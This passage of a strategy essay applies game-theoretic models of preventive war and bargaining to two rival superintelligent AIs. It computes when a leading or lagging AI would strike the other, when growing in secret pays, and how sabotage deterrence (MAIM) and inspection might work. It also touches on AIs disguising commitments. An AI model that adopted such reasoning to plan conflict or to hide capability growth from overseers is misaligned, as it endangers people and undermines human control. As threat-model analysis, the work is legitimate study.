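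To trust a copy, then, each side may need to search the other's data centres and factories, including hidden ones. Such a search is much closer to the inspections that states refuse. The rival developers' AIs might also have trouble reading each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that independently trained neural networks may not understand each other's commitments unless their developers planned for it. A superintelligence might overcome this problem, but it might also become better at disguising its commitments.

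Checking a rival's willingness to fight could also require enormous computation. Ideally, a check would take far less work than the original calculation and would be zero-knowledge, revealing only whether the claim was true. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites earlier results showing limits on how much work a check can save when the calculation relies on an outside source, even if nothing has to stay secret. A claim about military strength probably relies on such sources, including weapons tests and the behaviour of real machines. Willingness to fight depends on what the AI would choose in very many situations, and there may be no shortcut to finding out.

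An approximate estimate of p may be enough, because A makes a safe demand once the range of possible values of p is no wider than the total cost of war. If that cost is 0.2 of the prize, an inspection only has to narrow the range from 0.4 to 0.2 to prevent war. If the prize is so large that the cost is only 0.001 of it, the inspection has to narrow the range to 0.001. Inspection therefore has to be more precise when the fixed cost of war is smaller relative to the prize.

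Both AIs must also be willing to trust the secure box. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) reports a test of whether ten language models would disclose more when given technical evidence that their environment was secure than when given only a written assurance. Seven did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 more than doubled its disclosure. The other three disclosed less, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash by a wide margin. The result is weak evidence about superintelligences, which should understand security proofs much better, but it shows that a valid proof does not automatically produce trust.

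The order in which abilities arrive also matters, because an AI can develop a weapon alone but needs its rival's help to build a box that both trust. In the weeks before it has anyone to exchange copies with, the leader may already be able to attack. Clifton and colleagues had this kind of problem in mind when they warned that tools for cooperation could be risky to adopt early in a contest. The leader may also not want such tools. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) discusses monitoring of AI development by the United States and China and observes that if a lead could become decisive and lasting, the laggard might welcome monitoring but the leader would have little reason to accept it.

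### When inspectors are also spies

States face a version of this problem whenever they negotiate over weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspection thorough enough to catch cheating often reveals so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly build weapons and another tries to detect this. Inspections can support a deal only if some probability of detection is both high enough to deter cheating and low enough that the inspecting state would still keep its word. If inspectors learned nothing of military use, some level of inspection would always work, however quickly the inspected state could arm. The arms races Coe and Vaynman examined account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

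Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count in the shipyards, but could not agree on limits for armies and air forces. Verifying those limits would have required inspections, which Britain resisted partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its military stocks were. A superintelligence's large data centres would also be easy to count, but its algorithms and cyberweapons would be much harder to assess without inspections.

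Better technology can sometimes separate the two kinds of information. In negotiations over intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections at any place and time, then decided it could not accept them itself. It later devised a sensor for a Soviet missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. The treaty went ahead with more limited inspections. The secure box would similarly reveal the value of p but not the reasons for it.

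But a very intelligent inspector can learn a lot from a little information. Daley argues that better AI analysis helps monitors both detect violations and infer secrets from apparently harmless data. The inspecting side might learn things from a series of reports that it couldn't learn from any single one, and it can keep the data and analyse it later with better systems. If the laggard proved its strength every day, the leader could infer from a sudden fall in p when the laggard had made a breakthrough, and perhaps what it had been working on.

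Coe and Vaynman trace the difficulty to a commitment problem: the inspecting state cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns. DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this problem with their devices by assuming that the AIs can make this promise. Conditional disclosure can therefore remove secrecy as a cause of war only to the extent that superintelligences can make binding commitments.

### Opponents who would fight anyway

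Full disclosure would not prevent every war, though in most models of war caused by private information, two sides that know everything about each other always settle. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) illustrates this with a war that destroys a fraction d of the stakes, which are worth 1 in total. If A has a probability p of winning, its expected value from war is p(1 − d). B can avoid war by offering A that amount, which leaves B with 1 − p(1 − d). This is exactly d more than B's expected value from war, (1 − p)(1 − d). B should therefore always appease A, however much A's power lets it demand.

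Powell thinks this is a strange way to explain the Second World War. In the 1930s, Britain was uncertain what Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions to find out whether they would satisfy him. After he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became increasingly sure that it could not accept what he wanted, so more information made war more likely. Powell also cites Fearon's observation that after a few years, the two sides in a long civil war usually have a good understanding of each other's abilities and determination, yet they keep fighting.

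Powell attributes such wars to commitment problems, which can arise when power is shifting quickly. Even if a leader and a laggard inspected each other perfectly and agreed on p, they could still be unable to settle if either expected the other to use today's concessions to demand more later.

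## Growing power and the motive for a preventive strike

An AI that will be much stronger in a month will want a larger share of the prize then. It can promise not to ask for more, but nobody can enforce the promise. Its rival may therefore prefer a preventive strike, an attack made because the attacker expects to be relatively weaker later.

### Why a declining side fears the peace

Historians have long seen fear of a rising rival as a common cause of war. Fearon cites A. J. P. Taylor's view that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But Fearon had to explain why the rising side cannot prevent war by offering concessions while it is weak.

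He extended the bargaining model over many periods. In each one, the rising side demands a share of that period's prize, and the declining side either accepts or fights. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on. Let p1 be the rising side's chance of winning now and p2 its higher chance from the next period onwards. Once it has become stronger, the rising side will demand as much as its rival would rather give up than fight for, whatever it promised earlier. Before then, the most it can do is hand over the whole of the current period's prize. The declining side attacks if this single payment does not make up for all the worse bargains that will follow, which is the case when

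βp2 − p1 > c(1 − β)²

Here c is the declining side's fixed cost of war, relative to what the whole prize yields in one period. The discount factor, β, is the weight each side gives the next period relative to this one, so a patient side has a β close to 1.

Even a small shift in power can cause a war. If β is 0.99 and the declining side would lose the value of two full periods of the prize by fighting, the right-hand side is only 0.0002. If the rising side's chance of winning is 0.5 now, an increase to 0.506 is then enough. The loss from fighting matters so little partly because a fixed loss is small beside a long stream of benefits, and partly because the rising side makes all the demands in Fearon's model. If the declining side kept the peace, the rising side would later demand an amount equal to the loss the declining side had avoided.

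In this model, the declining side fears the peace terms it would have to accept as its rival grows stronger. It does not expect an attack, because its rival would rather avoid a war and can get what it wants by demanding it. Fearon's example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but controlling so much oil would have given it great bargaining power.

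A preventive war can happen even when both sides understand each other's goals and agree on who is stronger and who is gaining. Mutual inspection could make war more likely, by confirming the declining side's suspicion that it will grow weaker relative to its rival. The declining side has a commitment problem too, because it cannot bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms. If it could, its rival would gain no bargaining power by growing, and the declining side would have no reason to attack now.

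Germany's leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to press its stronger position in the Balkans, but Fearon thought such a promise so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. The fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon did not conclude that it caused the war on its own, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. A shift in power between two AIs could similarly make a war over hidden strength more likely, even if the shift were too small to cause a war by itself.

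### Powell's general condition

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and interstate wars. In each, two sides divide a stream of benefits and cannot commit to future divisions. Either side can use force to secure a share permanently, but force destroys part of the benefits, and the share each side could secure changes over time.

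Powell's 2006 article derives a condition for war from these features. Side 1 is rising and side 2 is declining. A prize worth 1 arrives every period, and the total value of the present prize and all future ones is V = 1/(1 − β). By fighting today, side 1 could secure M1 and side 2 could secure M2. By fighting in the next period, side 1 could secure a larger amount, M1′.

To prevent an attack, side 1 must offer side 2 at least M2. It can give up the whole of the current prize, which is worth 1. From the next period on, side 1 will never accept less than M1′, because it could get that much by fighting. Side 2 can therefore count on at most V − M1′ from then on, which is worth β(V − M1′) today. It fights if

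M2 > 1 + β(V − M1′)

Since V equals 1 + βV, this can be rearranged as

βM1′ − M1 > V − (M1 + M2)

The left-hand side measures how much stronger side 1 becomes in one period. The right-hand side is the total to be divided minus what the two sides could secure by fighting, which is the amount lost if they fight. War follows when the shift in power is larger than this loss.

Now let p be the rising side's chance of winning today and p + Δ its chance in the next period, and suppose that war destroys a fraction d of the prize. Then M1 is p(1 − d)V, M2 is (1 − p)(1 − d)V and M1′ is (p + Δ)(1 − d)V. Substituting these and dividing by V gives

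(1 − p)(1 − d) + β(p + Δ)(1 − d) > 1

For very patient sides, β is close to 1, and the condition becomes (1 + Δ)(1 − d) > 1, or

Δ(1 − d) > d

The declining side therefore strikes when d is less than Δ/(1 + Δ). If its chance of winning is about to fall by 0.25, it strikes when war would destroy less than 20% of the prize. The condition does not depend on the probability p, so a weak side and a strong side that expect the same fall in their chances have equally good reasons to attack.

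This condition is conservative because it assumes that the declining side would receive everything that peace saves. When it holds, no offer from the rising side can prevent war. Otherwise, a peaceful deal exists, but the sides may not reach it. If they would later split the savings equally, the declining side attacks when Δ(1 − d) is greater than d/2. If the rising side would take all the savings, as in Fearon's model, any shift in power is enough to make a patient declining side attack.

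Patience normally helps rivals cooperate, because patient rivals care more about being punished later for cheating. Powell explains that this works in repeated games where the balance of power stays the same. When power shifts, patience makes war more likely, because a concession today counts for less compared with everything that comes later. An AI that can expect to exist for millions of years, and cares about all of them, could be far more patient than any government.

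### Which AI is declining

In Goldstein's case the AIs are clearly the rising side, but two superintelligences would both be growing in capability, meaning whatever helps an AI win a war. Suppose they follow the same growth curve, with one a few weeks behind the other. Which one is in relative decline then depends on whether growth speeds up or slows down as capability rises.

If capability doubles every week at every level, an AI that is three weeks behind always has an eighth of the leader's capability, even as the absolute gap between them widens. If the chances of winning depend only on this ratio, Δ is zero, and the lead by itself gives neither AI a reason to strike preventively.

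If each improvement makes the next one come sooner, the laggard's relative power declines. In a simple model, capability is inversely proportional to the time left before some date at which it would become infinite. Real growth would have to slow down before that date, but the model illustrates what happens on the way. If the laggard stays three weeks behind, the leader is 1.3 times as capable when it has ten weeks left, twice as capable when it has three, and four times as capable when it has one.

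If growth levels off and both AIs face the same limit, the leader's power declines relative to the laggard's. The leader's improvements slow down as it approaches the limits of physics or computation, while the laggard is still improving quickly, so the ratio of the leader's power to the laggard's falls towards 1. But if the leader has already taken most of the world's chips and power stations, the laggard faces a lower limit, and could match the leader's algorithms and still be much weaker.

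Growth could also speed up first and level off later. Suppose the leader is 8 times as capable as the laggard today, will be 1,000 times as capable in a month, and will eventually lose its lead altogether. If the chances of winning follow the ratio of their capabilities, the leader would be almost certain to win in a month but would expect its chance to fall to one half later. By Powell's condition, it would attack in a month if d were below about a third. So the laggard has to fear a later attack, unlike the declining side in Fearon's model. If it foresees this attack, it would rather fight now, with a 1 in 9 chance of winning, than in a month, with a chance of about 1 in 1,000, because the war would destroy the same fraction of the prize either way.

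Recent experience shows that growth rates can change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026, summarised in Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that, at OpenAI, a measure of how badly models predict unseen text has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

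Rivals do not necessarily speed up at the same time. After METR's report came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, compared OpenAI's and Anthropic's records on an index of capabilities. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and it overtook its competitors. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor in late 2025, and it then took the lead. On this account, Anthropic may simply have adopted the same kind of training later. A superintelligent leader that expected its rival to copy its latest breakthrough would have to regard itself as declining relative to that rival, whatever the shape of the growth curve.

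Researchers disagree about whether AI progress will keep speeding itself up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the acceleration could compound very quickly, though she notes that faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the crucial question is whether progress would keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power. He thinks the recent doubling rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power prevents this, but that a shortage might still slow progress later. Two superintelligences might also be unsure which of them was declining relative to the other.

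### A lead of three weeks

Suppose two superintelligences each double in capability every week, and one is three weeks behind the other. The leader is then 8 times as capable. If each side's chance of winning a war is proportional to its capability, the leader would win with probability 8/9, or about 0.89.

If growth is about to level off and the laggard will catch up completely, the leader's chance of winning will fall to 0.5, a shift Δ of about 0.39. A patient leader then strikes when d is below about 0.28. If d is 0.2, for example, a war now is worth 0.89 × 0.8 = 0.71 of the prize to the leader. Once the laggard has caught up, it could get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 by fighting, so the leader could keep at most 0.6 in peace.

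If the leader will run away instead, its chance of winning can only rise from 8/9 to 1, so Δ is at most 1/9. The laggard then strikes when d is below 0.10, even though it will probably lose, because a small chance of winning everything is worth more than what it could expect from peace. For example, if d is 0.05, war is worth 1/9 × 0.95, or about 0.106 of the prize, to the laggard. After the leader has run away, it could secure 0.95 by fighting, which leaves at most 0.05 for the laggard.

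The thresholds change with the size of the lead:

| Lead | Ratio of capability | Leader's chance of winning now | Leader strikes if the laggard will catch up and d is below | Laggard strikes if the leader will run away and d is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 2 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 2 weeks | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| 3 weeks | 8 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 6 weeks | 64 to 1 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.015 |

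The longer the lead, the more the leader loses if the laggard catches up, and the less the laggard loses if the leader pulls far ahead. When the leader is three times as capable, both sides have the same threshold and strike if d is below 0.2. The leader's motive is stronger if the laggard will overtake it than if the laggard will only catch up. If a ratio of 8 to 1 will be completely reversed, the leader strikes when d is below about 0.44.

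The chance of winning might instead depend on the capability ratio raised to some power m, so that a leader r times as capable wins with probability rᵐ/(rᵐ + 1). If m is 2, a small advantage is more decisive, and a lead of three weeks has the same effect as a lead of six weeks in the table. If m is one half, the leader's chance of winning is only 0.74, and the thresholds are 0.19 for the leader and 0.21 for the laggard. The value of m might be high in a war fought mainly by breaking into computers, because the more capable side could find most of the flaws first, and low in a war over well-protected and widely scattered factories. Nobody knows the value of m for superintelligences, and it matters as much as the length of the lead, because doubling m has the same effect as doubling the lead.

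The AIs may also be unsure which way power will shift. Powell's 2004 version of the condition allows for this by using the expected shift. Suppose a leader with a three-week lead thinks it is equally likely to pull far ahead or be caught by the laggard. Its expected chance of winning then falls from 0.89 to 0.75, and it strikes when d is below about 0.12. To expect no decline, it must put the chance of pulling far ahead at 78% or more. A leader with a long lead is already close to certain victory, so its chance of winning can fall much further than it can rise.

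The danger is greater if the two sides forecast growth differently. If the leader expects growth to level off while the laggard expects the leader to pull much further ahead, each sees itself as the declining side, and with d at 0.05 both would want to strike. Inspecting each other's present strength would not settle this disagreement, although they could still compare their evidence about future growth. Patell and Guest (2026) make a related point about states in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They acknowledge that the United States may never be able to use powerful AI to shift the balance of power dramatically, but say that rivals who see its AI development as a severe enough threat may still be more likely to take extreme preventive action.

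### Shifts in power without growth

A rival's temporary weakness can create the same motive as its growth. Powell describes a model of civil war by Fearon in which a government is usually strong but occasionally becomes weak. The rebels fight during a weak period because the government will probably soon recover and break whatever promises it made. Suppose the laggard discovers a flaw in the software that runs the leader's factories. If the flaw raises the laggard's chance of winning from 1/9 to 1/2 until the leader repairs it, the laggard faces a loss of 0.39 and strikes when d is below about 0.28. The leader might promise better terms, but it would have no reason to honor them after the repair.

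A concession can also shift power if the thing conceded is useful in war. In 1939 Finland refused to give up some small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted in order to defend Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use the gain to demand more. For AIs, almost everything worth having is useful in war, because the data centres, energy and raw materials they would fight over are also sources of strength.

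Powell reports Fearon's surprising result that such concessions do not lead to war if each one changes the odds of winning only slightly. Instead, one side takes a little at a time, never so much that the other would rather fight. War requires a concession that changes the odds suddenly, as the loss of a mountain pass might. Powell found that when war destroys a fraction d of the prize, this jump must be at least d/(1 − d), or about 0.11 if d is 0.1. In a conflict between AIs, losing one data centre among thousands would hardly change the odds that much, but losing the only factory able to make the most advanced chips might.

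Even an unchanging balance of power may be too expensive to maintain. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Powell explains that a side may prefer to fight once if winning would free it from arming forever. Suppose that two equally strong AIs each hold half the prize and must each spend 30% of their half on weapons to deter the other. Peace is worth 0.35 to each. If war destroys a fraction d of the prize and the winner can disarm, an even chance of winning is worth 0.5(1 − d), so each prefers war when d is below 0.3. Both would do better to disarm together, but neither can rely on the other to stay disarmed.

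### Slow shifts

Powell's condition compares the losses war would cause with the shift in power in a single period, which makes slow shifts look harmless. Powell had earlier suggested that differences in economic growth change the balance of power between states too slowly to cause war in this way, although he admitted that plausible numbers for such simple models are very hard to find.

But the condition is sufficient for war, not necessary. The political scientist Colin Krainin showed in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017) that a slow shift can also cause a war if it persists for long enough. The reason is that the declining side can look beyond the next period. Let p be the rising side's chance of winning now and Δ the total shift by the time it is complete. Let s be the share of the prize's total value that falls before then. If the declining side waits, it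 can receive at most everything until the shift is complete, and afterwards whatever the rising side could not secure by fighting. The same algebra as before shows that it prefers to attack now if

(1 − s)(p + Δ) − p > d/(1 − d)

If s is close to zero, this is Powell's condition with the total shift in place of the shift in one period. Suppose the laggard catches up from a ratio of 8 to 1 over 39 weeks, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01 each week, and d is 0.1. Powell's condition requires a shift of at least 0.11. The change in any single week is far smaller, but the total shift is 0.39, so a patient leader attacks at the beginning.

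A slow shift is safer only if much of what the declining side cares about happens before the shift is complete. In this example, the leader keeps the peace if that share, s, is more than about 0.56, because the laggard can then concede enough in advance. A ruler who expects to hold power for another ten years might put that much weight on the next five. For an AI that cared equally about each of the next million years, s would be only 0.0001 even if the laggard took a century to catch up.

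### Whether gradual growth favours compromise

Some people who expect AI to improve gradually are more hopeful. They argue that as long as no AI can defeat everyone else, each will usually gain more by trading and compromising than by fighting. Even a powerful AI might want stable property rules, because it would need their protection if a newer system overtook it.

This argument is stronger for many AIs, where a group could punish an attacker, than for two AIs with no authority above them. The two AIs may agree that a permanent compromise would be better than war, and the rising side may sincerely want one today. Even so, the declining side attacks because the rising side's interests will change once it is stronger. If a newer system might overtake both, the rising side would have some reason to behave well. Whether that reason is strong enough depends on how likely such a system is and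 whether it would care how its predecessors had treated each other.

Gradual growth could still help by giving the AIs time to build ways of checking and binding each other, or to agree to slow or share their growth, as states sometimes did by letting a rival make compensating territorial gains. Two AIs that are only weeks apart may not have this time. But an attack also takes time to prepare. If the leader pulls far ahead within days, the laggard may have a strong motive to strike but no weapons ready, and it would then submit to the leader without a war.

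## Agreements to limit or share growth

If one AI's growth gives the other a reason to attack, the growing AI could offer to slow down or hand over some of its computing power. Most models of preventive war exclude such offers by assuming that the two sides can bargain over the prize but cannot change the shift in power.

### Trading power as well as the prize

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, dropped this assumption. In his model, two states bargain over two periods, and each offer divides both a territory and a stock of military resources. A state's share of the resources after the first period determines its chance of winning a war in the second. Chadefaux proved that war never occurs in equilibrium if a state's chance of winning rises smoothly from 0 to 1 with its share of the resources and the resources have no use except in war. This holds however large the shift in power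 would otherwise have been. The rising side gives up enough of its future strength to keep its later demands tolerable, so the other side doesn't have to trust it to show restraint.

Unlike giving up weapons, agreeing not to grow is a promise, which the rising side could break. The promise can still hold if breaking it would provoke an attack. In the earlier example, the leader has a three-week lead, and its chance of winning will fall from 0.89 to 0.5 if the laggard catches up. If war would destroy 20% of the prize, a patient leader would attack rather than accept a fall of more than 0.25 in that chance. Suppose the laggard agrees to stop growing when it is almost a third as capable as the leader. The leader's chance of winning is then just over 0.75, so it would attack if it saw the laggard start to catch up again. The laggard also gains from the deal, because it could now get 0.2 of the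 prize by fighting, compared with 0.09 at the start.

If the agreed limit were half the leader's capability, the leader's chance of winning a war would be 0.67 when the laggard reached it. The laggard catching up fully would lower that chance by only another 0.17, which is too little to justify a war, so nothing would stop the laggard from exceeding the limit. A leader that foresaw this would reject the deal and attack at the start. A limit on growth can therefore be too high to last, and even a low one works only if the leader notices a violation almost immediately.

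States have made bargains of this kind. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept the navy he was rebuilding at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking an attack. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, meant largely to check the fast-growing American fleet, involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, let Germany's economy grow but put French and German coal and steel under a common authority. The authority could not physically stop rearmament, but its monitoring would have given early warning of it. Chadefaux suspects that such restraint is more common than the historical record shows, because a state that expects its growth to cause a war may never attempt it.

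He also shows how these bargains can fail. A side that gives up power to one rival becomes weaker against all the others. In a three-player version of his model, a state may fight one neighbour because appeasing it would leave the state too weak in its dealings with another. A laggard that had handed half its chips to the leader would be in a poor position if a third developer's AI became superintelligent a month later.

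### Smooth concessions and sudden jumps

Chips are part of the prize as well as a source of strength, so an AI that receives them becomes both richer and more dangerous. Fearon showed in a 1996 conference paper, which Powell sets out, why gradual concessions of this kind need not lead to war. In every period, side 1 demands a new share of the territory, and side 2 accepts or fights. Side 1's chance of winning, p(x), depends on the share x that it already holds. War costs side 2 a fixed amount c2, measured in periods' worth of the whole prize, and β is again the discount factor. Side 1 always demands a share x′ that leaves side 2 exactly as well off as if it fought at once. This share satisfies

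βp(x′) + (1 − β)x′ = p(x) + (1 − β)²c2

If side 1's chance of winning equals its share, the equation becomes x′ = x + (1 − β)²c2. If β is 0.99 and war would cost side 2 ten periods' worth of the prize, side 1's share grows by 0.001 each period and takes 100 periods to rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

A sudden jump in p breaks the pattern. If side 1 is dissatisfied and the next piece of territory contains a mountain pass, side 2 would permanently lose the whole jump by ceding it, in return for one more period of peace on the old terms. In Fearon's version, where the cost of war is fixed, a jump of any size makes sufficiently patient sides fight. If war instead destroys a fraction d of the prize, the jump must reach Powell's threshold of d/(1 − d) before they fight.

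Computing power mostly fits the smooth case. Suppose two equally strong AIs have 1,000 data centres each, and each one's chance of winning is proportional to the number it holds. Handing over one data centre changes each AI's chance of winning by 0.0005. If d is 0.1, an AI would have to give up more than 220 at once to reach Powell's threshold. A transfer could have a larger effect than this, since the recipient can use the extra chips for research and gain more from them every week. In that case p would change more with each data centre but still wouldn't jump, and the AIs could respond by transferring fewer at a time.

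Even smooth concessions can fail if one side is less patient than the other. Chadefaux points out that Fearon assumed equal patience. A declining side that cares about the future wants a large concession now to make up for its later weakness, and a rising side that cares mainly about the present will refuse. Two AIs that valued the far future almost as much as the present would come close to Fearon's assumption. But nobody would have chosen their goals to make them equally patient, and one might care far more than the other about what it gets this year.

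An algorithmic discovery is much more like the mountain pass, because it can improve every chip an AI owns at once. Between two equal AIs, with d at 0.1, a discovery that made one of them 57% more capable would be enough to reach Powell's threshold. An AI also can't easily surrender a discovery. Chadefaux concedes that states cannot usually give up knowledge or experience, but replies that these matter mainly in combination with material resources, which states can give up. If a discovery doubled what one of two equal AIs could do with each chip, that AI could restore even odds by handing over a third of its chips. This would be dangerous for the discoverer, because if the recipient later worked out the same algorithm, it would be twice as capable as the discoverer.

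Sharing the discovery itself avoids this danger. An AI that shares an algorithm can keep using it, unlike a state that gives up land. If both AIs become twice as capable, the ratio of their capabilities stays the same, and if the chances of winning depend on that ratio, neither has a new reason to attack. A leader could agree to share future discoveries without giving up its existing lead. The obvious weakness is that each AI would have to disclose discoveries that its rival might never have learned about.

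### Growth that the rival cannot see

The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied hidden arming in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They observed that most large and rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in military strength. If a rival can see the investment, the threat of a preventive strike deters the state from making it, and peace holds. If the investment may go unseen, the state is tempted to arm in secret and reveal its new strength only once it has it. Its rival knows this and may attack on suspicion alone. They applied the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. They also found that the more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely a state is to launch one against a target that isn't arming.

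The leader and the laggard illustrate both cases. Suppose d is 0.2 and in peacetime they split the savings from not fighting equally. If the laggard does not grow, the leader gets 0.81 of the prize and the laggard 0.19. If the laggard catches up, each gets half. A war now is worth 0.71 to the leader and 0.09 to the laggard. When the leader can see everything, it would attack a growing laggard, because war now is worth more to it than half the prize later. Growing would therefore leave the laggard with 0.09 instead of 0.19, so it does not grow.

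When growth can be hidden, the laggard gains by growing in secret if it has more than a 24% chance of catching up unnoticed. To deter this, inspections must detect secret growth at least 76% of the time. Without good inspections, the leader does better to attack if it thinks the laggard is more than 32% likely to be growing in secret. As war becomes less destructive, the required detection rate rises and less suspicion is needed to make attacking worthwhile. With d at 0.05, the two figures are 94% and 7%. An innocent laggard can do little to prevent such an attack unless it can prove its innocence.

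Research inside a data centre is unusually easy to hide, since the same chips can serve customers or design a better AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that chips, computing power and data centres may be unreliable measures of a rival's progress, and that governments should also track new algorithms, new model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data. The Chinese company DeepSeek needed much less hardware for its R1 model, released in January 2025, than American developers had used for comparable systems, and senior American officials said that it surprised them. A government that judged progress by hardware might attack a rival that was stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service, or overlook a more important discovery.

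In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe reach a similar conclusion about arms control. The civilian and military uses of AI are so closely integrated that checking one would expose secrets about the other. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisable, for example by running them on distinct hardware. Two AIs could similarly try to confine research to marked machines that both could inspect. But a superintelligence might think of a better algorithm while managing factories, and marking the hardware would not prevent that.

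### Deterring AI projects by sabotage

The best-known proposal for stopping a rival's growth by threats concerns states. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that no major power would let a rival build a superintelligence that could dominate it, and that each would sabotage the other's project first. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. The attacks would form an escalation ladder, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. To keep the standoff stable, states would tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, build data centres away from cities and accept some inspection.

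Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation for an attack, while MAIM would work by preventing a rival's AI project from succeeding. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) therefore reply, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that MAIM does not need the features that made nuclear deterrence reliable, such as knowing who attacked. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, MAIM is a threat of preventive strike that deters visible arming. Most of the criticism concerns how visible AI development is.

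Hendrycks and his co-authors want to draw the main line at "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research with no human involvement. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that this is the last point at which anyone could react. Automation also increases gradually, so a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. And threatening sabotage to obtain inspections is circular if only inspections could show when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, and that deterrence can work with vague lines. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested it by taking down its power grid.

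Sabotage might also only delay a project. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argue that a state that gives in to the threat of attack loses its project just as it would if attacked, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the state to spend heavily on protection and might push it towards less dangerous methods, which is a considerably weaker claim than saying the threat would stop the project.

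Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that states would carry out the threat of sabotage. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If Fearon is right that advanced AI will not end nuclear vulnerability, states also have less reason to sabotage a rival, because a state that can still destroy its rival's cities has less to fear from the rival's superintelligence. But Mueller, in the same collection as Fearon, warns that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right.

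Other proposals try to make sabotage less tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also emphasises resilience. A state that expected to survive its rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack beforehand. In the bargaining model, resilience corresponds to a smaller Δ.

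### When the rivals are AIs

Deterrence by sabotage would in some ways work better between two superintelligences than between states. The RAND objection is much weaker, because an AI that agrees to stop growing keeps its present abilities and its share of the prize, whereas a state that gives up its project never gets the superintelligence. In the example above, the laggard would keep 0.19 of the prize by stopping and could expect only 0.09 from a war. Superintelligences would probably also understand the danger from each other's growth, whereas Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments do.

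Limited sabotage would be harder between AIs than between states, however, because an AI runs in its data centres and could be destroyed with them. If the laggard disabled the machines that the leader used for research, the leader might be unable to tell whether this was a warning or the start of an attempt to destroy it. The early stages of escalation would then offer little chance to back down.

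MAIM also requires each project to stay vulnerable to sabotage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival states to see and sabotage the work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. A superintelligence could presumably repair its own security flaws quickly, and it would want to, because a flaw that let a rival stop its research might also let the rival kill it. Two rival superintelligences might therefore start out able to sabotage each other but lose that ability within days. If one had a long head start, it might close its own flaws while the laggard's remained open, and then only the laggard would be deterred.

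MIRI suggests restricting a much earlier step, the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which others can observe more easily. For states, this means preventing superintelligence altogether. Two AIs that were already superintelligent could limit further growth in the same way, by agreeing on how many chips each may have and letting each other count them. Breaking the agreement would take new factories and power stations, which are hard to conceal and slow to build, so a violation would be visible long before it changed either side's odds of winning a war. A new AI that both trusted might also enforce the limit.

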